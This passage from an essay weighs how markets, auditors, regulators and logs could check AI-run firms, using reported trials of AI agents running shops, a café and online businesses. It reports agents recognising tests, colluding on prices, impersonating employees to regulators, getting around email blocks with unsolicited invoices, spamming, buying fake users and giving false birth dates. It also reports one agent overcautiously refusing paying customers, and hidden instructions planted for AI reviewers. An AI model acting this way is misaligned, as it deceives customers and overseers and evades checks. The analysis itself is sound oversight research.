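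Models may also recognize the test. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes how Claude Fable 5.2 remembered the research paper about the benchmark, including how the simulation calculates sales. Fable suspected that a supplier's closure was a set-up and that a customer's complaint was a test question. It placed small orders and paid about 40% more than it needed to for the same goods. It finished twelfth with $9,628, though Andon Labs attributed only part of the poor result to this caution.

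Volkswagen's software also behaved differently when it recognized a test, but it is hard to predict how a language model's behavior would change. It might act more honestly if it infers that examiners are watching, or less honestly if it infers that the suppliers aren't real.

### Rival machines on the same street

In Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive version of Vending-Bench, several models run vending machines at the same location and can e-mail, trade with and pay one another. Competition adds an outside check, because each model can lose customers to its rivals, but the models can also communicate and agree not to compete.

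Reece (2026) describes a July 2026 game in which the models were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, promising that they would all sell out at a profit. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

Suppose three machines sell a total of 30 bottles a day and customers always choose the cheapest. If all three charge $2.15, each sells 10 bottles and makes a daily profit of $6.50. If Sol drops its price to $2.14, it sells all 30 and makes $19.20 a day until the others respond. This temptation to cheat usually makes cartels fragile, and here it protected customers a little. That protection is unreliable, because rivals who expect to compete for a whole year also have reasons to keep a deal, and pricing algorithms can learn to collude without exchanging messages.

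Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements in that round, Sol two and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 one, according to Vending Times (2026). Opus 5 earned its record balance of $11,182 when it ran a machine alone, according to TechFeed, although both Vending Times and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* linked that balance to the broken agreements. Against rivals, Opus 5 came second despite breaking the most agreements. It made about $7,000, compared with about $7,400 for Sol and about $3,200 for Kimi.

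Models differ a lot in their willingness to collude. Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations, according to the company's *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. It also earned less than Opus 5 when running a vending machine alone, but its refusal to collude can't explain that, since it had nobody to collude with.

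The wording of the instructions may matter as much as the model. *Andon Labs*, a summary of Anthropic's report on its Mythos Preview model, describes an Arena prompt that threatened to shut down agents that earned too little. The threat is harsh, but competitive markets treat firms in much the same way, and an owner under pressure might write a similar prompt.

### Shops and a café

Experiments with real businesses add customers who can complain and staff who can argue, and they show how much the models' faults have varied. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small automated shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, with instructions to make a profit and avoid bankruptcy. Customers talked it into discounts, it sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, and for a while it told people to send payments to an account it had hallucinated.

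The shop's customers made the business worse. They were Anthropic employees, who found it easy and fun to get a bargain. Andon Labs, which helped run the shop, found the same weakness in its other vending machines. It wrote in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that its agents regularly put pleasing customers ahead of profit. None had made a meaningful profit, even though staff often stepped in to help.

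Holmström and Milgrom's model would not have predicted this, because the instructions rewarded profit and the agents gave it away. They probably did so because their developers had trained them to help whoever was writing to them. A year later, some models in the simulation were refusing most refunds. An agent can therefore be more or less generous than its owner wants, and customers have no reason to correct one that is too generous.

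In 2026 Andon Labs moved on to larger premises, with an agent called Luna running a shop in San Francisco and another, Mona, running a café in Stockholm. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reported that the café took in 44,000 kronor, about $4,659, in its first two weeks. Mona hired two baristas, bargained with suppliers and sold a startup the right to name a pastry for three months. These are real achievements, but the 44,000 kronor was sales revenue, and the café also had to pay for wages, stock and a $13,000 deposit.

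Mona missed its main wholesaler's order deadline five times and had to buy emergency supplies at higher prices. A barista had to come in on his day off to receive one delivery at 5 a.m. Mona also placed ten orders with another supplier in 48 hours, which wasted $106 in delivery fees, and bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove.

More seriously, Mona wrote to city regulators under the names of two employees. The regulators would have had little reason to doubt the e-mails. The employees were best placed to object, since they knew what they had written. At a firm with no employees, Mona would have had no real employees' names to use, but nobody there would have recognized the deception either.

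### An agent with a day to grow an app

The shops and the café had experimenters close by. Bottleneck Labs, which also tests AI agents, gave its agents much more freedom. In *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, it put GPT-5.6 Sol in charge of a small iPhone app for 24 hours, with its own computer, $350 and the instruction "Grow this business as much as possible, now."

The agent improved the app's code and then looked for ways to advertise. Bot detectors repeatedly blocked it, and technical errors kept it from buying advertisements on Apple's and Meta's services. It also behaved well at times. Before promoting the app on a support forum for patients with a bowel disorder, it asked the forum's founder for permission. When a bot detector stopped it from posting, the founder agreed to post for it.

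As the deadline approached, the agent arranged to pay $99.50 for 50 testers to raise the user count, and it offered them an incentive to buy the app. It also sent a lot of unwanted e-mail to existing test users and changed the price six times, ending at zero. The number of users rose from 61 to 66, the app earned no new revenue, and Bottleneck Labs put the total loss at $447.

The agent was measured on growth, and it sacrificed revenue and users' goodwill for it. Bot detectors limited the damage, but they blocked honest advertising as readily as spam. That may have pushed the agent towards dishonest methods, because buying fake users was one of the few options it still had. A better check would let properly identified agents advertise and block only those that break the rules.

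### Invoices for work nobody ordered

Bottleneck Labs then repeated the trial with seven leading models (*7 AI models ran real businesses*, 2026). It gave each model 72 hours, a computer, $300 in a bank account, an e-mail address and an account with the payment company Stripe, and told it to make as much money as possible.

Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 started a service that checked publicly available code for faults. It sent free reports to the code's owners and offered to sell them a deeper audit. When it reached its e-mail provider's limit, it bought a subscription from a second provider and sent 113 more messages before that provider temporarily blocked it too.

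Qwen then put its sales messages in invoices to get around the block, since Stripe e-mails every invoice to the customer. It sent 50 invoices, for $49 to $599 each and $12,350 in total, to people who hadn't ordered anything. In its recorded reasoning, Qwen considered whether this was too aggressive but concluded that it was a legitimate sales method because the recipients had already received a free report. xAI's Grok 4.5 sent another $81 in invoices the same way, bringing the total to $12,431.

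Grok had set up a service that rewrote CVs. It collected hundreds of addresses from a forum where people advertise that they are looking for work, and sent them repeated offers. Some recipients asked it to stop. One started a public thread to ask whether others were getting the same messages, which were arriving about three times a day.

Bottleneck Labs stopped Qwen's run when it saw the complaints, and Grok's when it learned what Grok was doing. It cancelled all the invoices. The seven agents had sent 2,797 e-mails and earned nothing from customers. They had spent about $360 of their $2,100, and the computing needed to run them cost about $2,800 more. Most of them were idle much of the time, and Meta's Muse put itself to sleep for more than 40 hours straight.

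The e-mail providers acted first. Their limits work within hours because they depend mainly on message counts and don't require anyone to judge whether an offer is honest. But neither block stopped the business. Qwen paid for another provider after the first and switched to invoices after the second. Each company could see only its own part of what Qwen was doing. If the providers had been able to warn Stripe, the invoices might never have gone out, although sharing warnings would also harm honest businesses flagged by mistake.

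The complaints worked because people at Bottleneck Labs read them and wanted the harm to stop. In an AI-run firm, the agent that provoked an angry e-mail might be the only one to read it. An owner who was making money might also have been slower to act. The 50 invoices averaged $247, so one payment would have nearly doubled Qwen's starting money.

### Fifteen businesses and twelve sales

*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the most recent trial, which used newer models and stricter rules. On November 30, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five online businesses of their own design, with $1,000 for each business. Andon Labs banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours. Each business also had to sell something customers couldn't get just by asking a chatbot.

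All fifteen businesses in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lost money, even before counting the cost of running the models. The table adds up the results for individual businesses and uses Faisal's figures for revenue.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Total loss | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $447 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $1,013 | $203 |
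| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $1,282 | $256 |

Astra came first by doing very little. It spent only about $65 a business on advertising, would not agree to websites' terms of service on its businesses' behalf, and asked for human help 21 times. It also applied the 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it refused paying customers, including a Santa actor who was available in time. Fable found customers for reports on building energy rules and for printed funeral programmes, but spent more on advertising than it earned. All the sales came through Google advertisements. About 1.7% of people who clicked on Fable's advertisements bought something, compared with a typical 4% for businesses run by people.

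Each business faced the simplest kind of market discipline, losing money because customers didn't buy. If losses continued at the same rate, Neon's average business would use up its $1,000 in about 12 days, Fable's in 16 and Astra's in 36. Alchian's argument about selection applies here too, since the business that attempts least would survive longest. A longer trial might reverse the ranking if Fable's advertising brought in repeat customers.

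The losses had little to do with honesty. Neon twice gave a made-up birth date on a sign-up form and promised customers things it didn't yet have. Fable refused to give a false birth date, calling it "a false statement about identity." Their choices about the birth date don't seem to have affected sales, because customers never saw the forms.

None of the agents sent spam or false invoices on the scale of the summer trials. The ban on unsolicited messages is an obvious explanation, but the models were also newer and the businesses had more money for advertising. Andon Labs could test the effect of the ban by running the same models again without it, but this would risk sending strangers more spam and false invoices.

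### Who stopped what

The trials involved several outside checks, but each mostly dealt with one sort of problem.

| Trial | Main problems | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's office shop | Sales below cost, an imaginary payment account | A small budget; customers mostly took the bargains |
| Stockholm café | Wasteful orders, e-mails in employees' names | Baristas, who could point out some of the mistakes |
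| One app, 24 hours | Paid users, unwanted e-mail | Bot detectors and the deadline |
| Seven businesses, 72 hours | Unwanted e-mail, invoices for work not done | E-mail providers, then complaints, then the experimenters |
| Fifteen businesses, 77 hours | Unprofitable advertising, false birth dates | Customers who didn't buy, and the experimenters' rules |

The table doesn't include courts, auditors or investors. A three-day experiment is too short for a lawsuit, and none of these businesses had shareholders who could sell their shares. The experimenters did much of what regulators do in an ordinary market. They set the rules, watched the agents and could stop a business immediately, without a hearing.

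### Mistakes and misconduct

The 120 eggs and the false invoices can be separated by asking whether a more capable agent with the same goal would have done the same thing, though reports of these trials often list them together as AI blunders. A better café manager would not have bought the eggs, but a better negotiator who cared only about the bank balance might still invent a competing quote, and would probably make it more believable.

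Some cases are hard to classify. Qwen dishonestly billed people for audits they hadn't ordered and it hadn't done, but the invoices were also bad business. Mona may have used its employees' names because it thought a city official would want to hear from a person, without planning to gain from it. It still deceived the official, and a regulator would have good reason to object whatever the motive.

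More capable models should make fewer mistakes, but there is no similar reason to expect them to misbehave less. GPT-6 Sol earned 50% more than GPT-5.6 Sol in the vending simulation, and it was also the first GPT model that Andon Labs saw lying to suppliers. Grok 4.7 made far more money than earlier versions but misbehaved in more ways than either of the models Andon Labs tested alongside it. But GPT-6 Astra made still more money and never lied, so developers can evidently produce a capable model that behaves honestly in this test.

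Incompetence also makes misconduct easier to catch. Grok's spam drew a public complaint because Grok wrote to the same people several times a day. An agent that sent each person one polite, slightly misleading offer might have gone unnoticed. If models become more competent before they stop deceiving people, outsiders could notice a smaller share of their misconduct even if the amount stays the same.

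### Why three days is too short

Fifteen businesses running for 77 hours add up to about 48 days of operation. If an AI-run firm did something seriously wrong once a year on average, there would be only about a 12% chance of it happening at all during a trial of this size. Slow changes are even harder to observe. Wrenfield's visits shrank from 50 minutes to 35 over two years, and its records would have looked normal over any three days.

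The size of the business also matters. With $300, Qwen could afford a second e-mail provider but not a hundred. A large firm could hire lawyers to answer complaints, spread its messages over many accounts or buy a rival. It would also have more future profit to lose, so it might behave better than Bottleneck Labs' agents, which had no future business to protect from the start.

Bottleneck Labs recorded every message, action and piece of reasoning, so it could see conduct that no customer would have noticed. Researchers could use such records to measure a detection rate directly. For example, they could run simulated home care agencies for several years. The software would record every patient's falls but publish only what each agency chose to report, and separate teams acting as families, inspectors and investors would try to find the agencies that had gone wrong. Comparing their findings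 with the full record would show how much they missed and how long they took, which researchers can only infer for human firms.

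## Whether the checks need records that people can read

Outsiders will rarely get as full a record of a large AI-run firm as Bottleneck Labs had of its agents, and they might not be able to follow one if they got it. These limits would severely weaken some outside checks but hardly affect others.

### Prices that nobody has to understand

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that no central planner could gather the knowledge an economy depends on, because much of it concerns particular places and moments, such as a half-empty ship or an idle machine. Prices coordinate people instead. If a source of tin disappears, tin becomes more expensive, so manufacturers use less of it or switch to substitutes, and the makers of those substitutes adjust in turn. Nearly all of them do this without knowing, or needing to know, what happened to the tin.

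By the same reasoning, customers can penalize a firm without reading its files. Someone whose parcels keep arriving broken will change couriers, and the old courier loses money whether a manager or a program planned the deliveries. It would lose that money even if nobody could explain how it made its decisions.

Kulveit and colleagues, by contrast, expect that people may be unable to supervise AI labour closely because it will be too fast, large and complex. This would matter most for audits, lawsuits, journalism and much regulation, because they depend on documents and witnesses.

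| Outside check | What it can use without the firm's own records | What it needs records or witnesses for |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Late visits, broken parcels, high prices | Whether a service was necessary or good enough |
| Investors and lenders | Missed payments, unpaid dividends | Whether profits are real and likely to last |
| Auditors | Balances that a bank confirms | Nearly everything else in the accounts |
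| Regulators | Road tests, hospital claims | What the firm knew about a danger |
| Courts | The injury itself | Whether the firm took reasonable care |
| Rivals | Prices, and products they can buy and take apart | Software they can't inspect |
| The press | Victims' stories, visits to supposed offices | Proof of what the firm intended |

Hayek's argument is limited in Wrenfield's case because a price reflects only what buyers and sellers know and act on, and families don't know which falls a longer visit would have prevented. Hayek also accepted that prices work less well when they are rigid, and that the pressure that would have changed them then acts on the other terms of a contract. Medicare fixes Wrenfield's price, and the length of the visit changed instead.

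He also thought decisions should be left to the person on the spot, because statistics leave out details that person can see. An aide who notices a loose rug, for example, knows about a hazard that a published fall rate doesn't show. At Wrenfield, though, the software decides how long the aide can stay.

### Long reports and slow readers

Companies' annual reports offer some evidence of what happens when records are public but hard to read. Li (2008), in *Annual report readability, current earnings, and earnings persistence*, scored them with the Fog Index, which estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs:

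Fog = 0.4 × (words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables).

American annual reports filed between 1994 and 2004 averaged 19.4 on the Fog index, according to a 2006 draft of Li's paper, which covered 55,719 of them. A report gets that score if it has 25 words per sentence and 23.5% of its words are long. Scores of 18 or more count as unreadable. Editorials in the *Wall Street Journal* averaged 15.2.

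After allowing for size, industry and other differences, companies that lost money wrote reports that were about 20% longer than those of profitable companies but only slightly harder to read, with Fog scores about 0.16 higher. Reading difficulty was more strongly linked to later results. Among profitable companies, profits faded faster at those with harder-to-read reports.

Managers may have been using difficult language to hide bad news, as Li suggested, but a company in trouble may also have more to explain. Bloomfield (2008) weighed several explanations in *Discussion of "Annual report readability, current earnings, and earnings persistence"*. *The Fog Index in Accounting Research* points out that such studies cannot easily separate difficult language from other sources of complexity. Enron's notes about its partnerships were probably hard to read for both reasons.

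Investors can also miss information that is stated plainly. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) compared US companies' annual and quarterly reports from 1995 to 2014 with the same companies' reports from a year earlier. One of its measures of similarity is the number of words two texts share divided by the number that appear in either. "We expect demand to increase" and "We expect worldwide demand to increase" share five of six words, so their similarity is 0.83. "We expect weakness in sales" shares only two of eight words with the first sentence, which gives 0.25.

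Share prices hardly moved when companies filed heavily altered reports, although 86% of the changes were negative in tone. Prices came to reflect the bad news over the following months. An investor who bought the companies that changed their reports least and bet against those that changed them most would have earned an extra 0.34–0.58% a month, or up to 7% a year, after adjusting for standard measures of risk.

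In February 2010, for example, the medical company Baxter filed a report that mentioned its Colleague drug pump almost three times as often as the previous year's had. Baxter also warned in the report of "substantial additional charges" related to the pump. Investors didn't react. About two months later, the *New York Times* reported that regulators were tightening the rules for such pumps, and then that Baxter was recalling Colleague. The shares fell by more than 20% in the two weeks around those articles.

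Cohen and colleagues found that the delayed reaction was weaker when more investors had downloaded both years' reports, presumably to compare them. This suggests that AI readers could help, because software can compare two reports in seconds. But investors eventually reacted to Baxter because the problem cost the company money, and Wrenfield's falls don't cost Wrenfield money.

### Five months to reconstruct one afternoon

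On May 6, 2010, US share indices fell about 5% in five minutes, then rebounded. During this "Flash Crash", more than 300 shares and funds fell by over 60%, and some shares that had cost $30 traded for a penny. *The SEC Must Not Kill The CAT* (Schiffrin, 2025) puts the temporary loss at nearly $1 trillion.

The trading had left billions of electronic records, but exchanges kept them in different forms. The SEC's staff couldn't reliably remove duplicate orders or put events from different sources in the right sequence. The SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012) reports that the staff took nearly five months to combine more than 5.3 billion records from four exchanges, which covered only about 90% of the day's activity.

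The official report was also open to dispute. It gave a prominent role to one investor's large sale of futures, which are contracts to trade at a set price on a later date. CME Group (2010), which runs the futures exchange, replied that the investor was hedging, or protecting an existing portfolio against losses. It added that the sale made up only 1.3% of that day's trading in the contract, and less than 9% of trading during the sale.

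The market recovered long before anyone could explain the crash. The futures exchange's software paused trading for five seconds, and buyers returned. Regulators then began testing similar pauses, called circuit breakers, for individual shares, months before the reconstruction of the crash was ready. A circuit breaker needs only a price, so it can protect a market even when nobody understands what is happening in it. But regulators couldn't tell from prices alone whether somebody had manipulated the market or which other rules needed changing.

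### Companies that write for software

Companies increasingly expect software to read their reports. In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, Cao, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested whether this changes what companies write. They estimated how much software read each report from downloads by internet addresses that fetched reports in large batches. Companies that expected more of these downloads filed reports that were easier for software to process. Other downloads were not linked to how easily software could process the reports, according to a summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

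A sharper test became possible in 2011, when Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published word lists designed for finance. For years researchers had measured a report's tone by counting words from a general Harvard dictionary, which treats words such as "liability" as negative even though they are routine in accounting. After many investors' programs adopted the new lists, companies whose reports were often read by software began avoiding the words on the new negative list, but didn't similarly avoid those on the Harvard list.

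The timing and the difference between the lists suggest that companies were writing for the software. If they had just had less bad news, both kinds of negative word should have become rarer. The effect was stronger among companies that needed outside finance, which had more to gain from a good score. Managers with many software readers also sounded more positive and excited on calls with investors, where programs can analyse their voices.

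A company can avoid a word without lying, and the study doesn't show that investors lost money because of it. Some of the adaptation was probably useful, since investors traded sooner after companies filed reports that software could process easily. But a measure of tone becomes less reliable when companies know how it works. *The Effects of Sentiment Evolution in Financial Texts* found that words on the 2011 negative list became less negative over time in annual reports, so a program that still gives them their original weight may misjudge a company.

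Disclosure written by AI for AI could take this much further. Wrenfield's software could test a thousand drafts on a copy of the model that investors use and publish the one that scores best, without making any false statements. It could also include instructions to the investors' model in the text. In July 2025 *Nikkei* reported that 17 research papers contained hidden instructions for AI reviewers to praise them, some in white text that a person wouldn't see. Investors could make both tactics harder by using several different models, keeping their methods private and relying more on figures from outside the company.

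### What a complete log could add

An optimist can answer that AI-run firms could leave much better records than firms run by people. A human manager who shortened visits might have made the decision on a phone call and later misremembered why. Wrenfield's planning system could record every option it considered and every change it made to a patient's assessment. An inspector could then ask another AI, in ordinary English, when the visits got shorter and what reasons the system had recorded.

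Sampling makes the size of the log less of an obstacle. If the system makes 20 decisions a day about each of 4,000 patients, it makes about 29 million a year, far too many for anyone to read. But if one entry in ten is false, a random sample of 50 will contain at least one false entry 99.5% of the time. The inspector still has to recognize the false entry, which may require other records. For example, a reworded account of a fall can look accurate until someone compares it with the hospital's claim.

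In an early test, *Bloated Disclosures* (Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev, 2023) used an OpenAI model to summarize company managers' written commentaries and their calls with investors. The summaries were much shorter than the originals and explained share price reactions better, but they exaggerated the originals' tone, whether positive or negative. Models have improved greatly since then, but even an accurate summary will mislead readers if the original report is misleading.

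A summary also can't reliably supply information that nobody recorded. At the time of the Flash Crash, exchanges' logs didn't identify the customer behind each order, so a manipulator could avoid detection by spreading trades across several brokers. The SEC wrote that "no amount of technical sophistication" would detect such a scheme without a consistent customer identifier. In 2012 it ordered the exchanges to build a shared log that would include this identifier, called the consolidated audit trail.

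A complete log is therefore useful only if it is truthful, the firm can't destroy it and someone independent can read it. Truthfulness is easier to check in share trading because the buyer, the seller and usually an exchange each have their own record of a trade. Wrenfield's log would come from the software whose conduct is in question. A model's written reasoning may also omit what influenced its decision. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet test questions with hints to the answers. When the hints changed its answer, it mentioned them only about a quarter of the time.

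Parts of a log can be checked against outside records. Federal law already requires electronic records of when home care visits start and end under Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. If Medicare required the same, and the data went straight from aides' phones to the government, Wrenfield's software couldn't change a 35-minute visit to a 50-minute one in those records.

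Technology can also make it harder to rewrite or destroy a log. Wrenfield could send an outsider a digital fingerprint of each day's entries, a short code that would no longer match if anyone later altered them. This would expose tampering but wouldn't show that the entries were originally true. The outsider would also need a full copy to prevent a repeat of Andersen's shredding.

Access to records is partly a political question, because even a log that regulators built after a crash of this size can lose support once people stop worrying about the next one. The SEC at first estimated that the consolidated audit trail would cost about $4 billion to build, and it replaced a plan for real-time reporting with a deadline of 8 a.m. the next trading day. The trail is now running, but WatersTechnology's *The Consolidated Audit Trail faces an uncertain fate* describes renewed pressure on it from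 politicians and exchanges. Schiffrin, who works for a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, wants the SEC to keep it.

### Which checks would survive

Some checks on an AI-run firm would work even if nobody could read its records or understand its software. Customers would still turn away from a firm that delivered parcels late or sold broken goods, and rivals would still undercut a wasteful one. Regulators could still measure exhaust fumes or count hospital admissions, provided they had the legal power and the money.

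Whether courts need readable records would depend on the legal rule. Such records matter more under negligence than under strict liability, because a court can hardly judge whether Wrenfield took reasonable care if nobody can establish what it knew. Even under strict liability, a patient would have to prove that short visits caused the fall.

Without records that people can read, financial audits would lose most of their value, except for checking items that outsiders can confirm, such as bank balances. Investors would still see whether they received their dividends but would have little basis for judging whether the profits would last. Reporters could interview patients and aides but would struggle to show that the company had known about the danger.

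The surviving checks mostly detect harm after it has happened. This may be acceptable for late parcels, but not for an airliner such as the 737 MAX, where somebody needed to find the design fault before passengers boarded.

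## Markets where AI agents buy, invest and audit

Customers and rivals can punish a bad firm without reading its records, but they may soon leave their shopping and pricing to AI systems. Investors and auditors may hand much of their work to AI too. Checks on an AI-run firm would then be faster and cheaper than today's, but the systems doing the checking might make the same mistakes as the firm's own software.

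### What AI shoppers respond to

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop to find out how AI agents choose products. Each page showed eight products of one kind, such as staplers or toothpaste, in two rows of four. The researchers randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels, and asked the agents to pick something that would suit a typical person.

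The agents preferred cheaper and better-rated products, but a product's position also strongly affected their choices. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row raised its chance of selection by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 from 4.5% to about 22%. Other models favoured other columns, and telling them to ignore position made little difference. For a product with a 10% chance of selection, an "Overall Pick" label raised that chance to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model, while a "Sponsored" label lowered it slightly.

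In Microsoft's simulated market, *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), customers' agents searched for a restaurant or a building contractor, questioned the businesses' agents and paid for one offer. A purchase had value only if it met all of the customer's requirements. When the researchers gave the customers' agents the three best-matching businesses, the strongest models came close to the best possible result.

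Longer lists of search results made the agents do worse. Going from 3 results to 100 cut customers' total gains by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. One likely reason is that the agents hardly compared offers. They accepted the first offer they received 60–100% of the time and, in most cases, almost never accepted the third. In such a market, a home care agency that replies in one second could beat a better one that takes a minute to work out what the patient needs.

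Allouah and colleagues found that a single update to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top. A firm could therefore suddenly lose customers even though neither its product nor what its customers want has changed. The models they tested are now well over a year old, and the details have probably changed.

### Sellers who write for software

Sellers can learn what leads AI shoppers to choose a product. Allouah and colleagues told a second AI model to rewrite one product's description without inventing features. In three-quarters of the tests, the new description made no significant difference, but in others the product's market share rose by as much as 24 percentage points.

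In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured how much more a product could cost before a model stopped favoring it for its wording. They showed the model two closely matched products, added a sentence such as "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" to one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. They tested six kinds of wording. At equal prices, the model chose the product with the added wording at least 95% of the time for every kind, but the price increase needed to offset the wording ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, or about $21 on $100 headphones. A popularity claim may be useful information if it is true, but the model had no way to check it.

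In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) used newer models to test what can happen when every seller uses AI. They took ten real data-gathering programs advertised as providing information from Amazon, and ten more for Instagram. They ran every program on every task beforehand, so they knew which ones could answer each question. An AI agent then wrote each program's description over 19 rounds. It was instructed to get the program selected more often, with no mention of honesty or exaggeration. The buyers, agents running Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, saw only the descriptions.

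Sellers running on each of the five models tested began to overstate what their programs could do. For four of the models, the exaggeration was mild and buyers did about as well as before. Sellers running on the fifth, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, copied one another's claims until the descriptions were nearly alike, and buyers then mostly chose the first program listed. Their success rate on the Amazon questions fell from 89% to about 30%, barely better than choosing at random.

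The Gemini sellers exaggerated only mildly when their instructions included a sentence asking them to claim only what their programs returned. But a vendor writes its own agent's instructions and could leave that sentence out. Sellers in the experiment also didn't face the main penalty for exaggerating, because buyers started afresh with every question and couldn't avoid a program that had failed them before.

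### Stronger and weaker agents

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 company employees let Claude trade their belongings. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell, then bargained without consulting them again. In the version of the market whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. One person got a duplicate of a snowboard he already owned, but most participants were satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

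Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market. In two of them, it randomly assigned each person an agent running either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, a sizeable difference when the median price was $12. Opus sold one broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

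The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, compared with 4.05 for Opus's deals. Users may therefore find it hard to judge the quality of their own AI shopper, much like the quality of home care. If so, families might not abandon a poor agent, and a company like Wrenfield that could afford a better negotiator would have a lasting advantage over them.

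### High prices without an agreement

The models in Vending-Bench Arena fixed prices by e-mail, but pricing programs can also keep prices high without exchanging messages. Calvano and colleagues showed this in 2020 with a simple method called Q-learning. The program keeps a score for each price it could charge, given what everyone charged last time. It tries prices, partly at random, and raises the scores of those that lead to higher profits over time.

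Suppose two sellers each earn $10 a day at a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns $18 that day. If the other then cuts its price too, and both earn only $5 a day for the next four days, the first seller has gained $8 and lost $20. After enough trials, a learning program gives undercutting a low score. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, programs learned to charge high prices and to respond to a price cut with a temporary price war, without being instructed to do either.

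Language models can also collude on prices. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1 set prices repeatedly, and tested what would bring prices down. They instructed "patient" agents to care about long-run profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
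| One patient agent, one that cares only about the present | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program | 2–8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Adding a third seller raised prices, though adding more rivals eventually helped customers. Differences between the sellers also mostly helped customers, but when the sellers' models differed in size, the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Keppo and colleagues cite similar evidence from real markets by Assad and colleagues, who found that pricing software raised profit margins only if all local competitors used it.

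The information agents receive can also affect their prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a market where every customer buys from the cheapest seller, which ought to push prices down to cost. Agents that saw each rival's past prices and set a new price every period kept prices high. Agents that received only a summary of their own results, and changed their pricing plan every 25 or 50 periods, drove prices down almost to cost. A regulator who read only the agents' instructions could therefore miss the main cause of high prices. Limiting the data that rivals share might work better, and the US Justice Department took that approach in its case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords.

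Medicare sets Wrenfield's price, but rivals' software might still learn to avoid competing on quality. If two agencies can see how long each other's visits last, each may learn that the other will match any longer visits it offers, raising costs for both without winning either of them patients. This is speculation, but the incentive is the same as the one to avoid price competition.

### Auditors who read everything

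Human auditors usually examine a sample of a company's transactions. This works well when false entries are common but poorly when they are rare. Suppose a company records a million transactions and 100 of them are false. A random sample of 60 has about a 0.6% chance of including any of them. An AI auditor could read all one million. If it recognized 80% of the false entries and wrongly flagged one honest entry in a thousand, it would raise about 1,080 alerts, of which 80 would be real. A team could follow up on that many if it could check them with banks and customers.

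This would be a large improvement on sampling, and human audits could be much better. The PCAOB, which inspects the auditors of US listed companies, found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinion in 39% of the audits it reviewed in 2024. That rate overstates the problem across all audits, because the board tends to pick risky ones to inspect.

There is much less evidence that AI is already improving audits. Britain's Financial Reporting Council reported in June 2025 that the six largest audit firms weren't formally measuring how their automated tools, some of which use AI, affected audit quality. Reading every entry wouldn't have exposed Wirecard's fraud if its forged bank documents matched its forged accounts, so an AI auditor would still have needed to contact the bank.

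AI investors could make share prices react faster to bad news, but they could also learn not to compete. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated traders that learn by trial and error. The traders learned to trade less aggressively on what they knew, which kept their profits high and left prices less informative. In some conditions this happened because they punished one another, as Calvano's sellers did, and in others because they shared the same learning bias. Either way, a firm's share price would be slower to reflect misconduct that the traders had already noticed.

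### Two auditors and the same missed fraud

A shared bias is an example of correlated error, which limits how much a second checker can add. Suppose two auditors each miss 20% of frauds. If m is the share that each one misses and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both miss is

m² + ρ·m(1 − m).

If the two auditors' misses have a correlation of 0.6, the chance that both miss a fraud is 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.16, or 13.6%. The table shows what happens to 1,000 frauds, of which the first auditor misses 200.

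| Auditors' errors | Frauds that both miss | Extra frauds the second auditor catches |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 40 | 160 |
| Correlated at 0.6 | 136 | 64 |
| Identical | 200 | 0 |

A less accurate second auditor can be more useful than a more accurate one if its errors are less correlated with the first auditor's. If the second auditor missed 30% of frauds but its errors were independent of the first's, only 60 of the 1,000 frauds would get past both. That is less than half as many as with the more accurate auditor whose errors correlate with the first's at 0.6.

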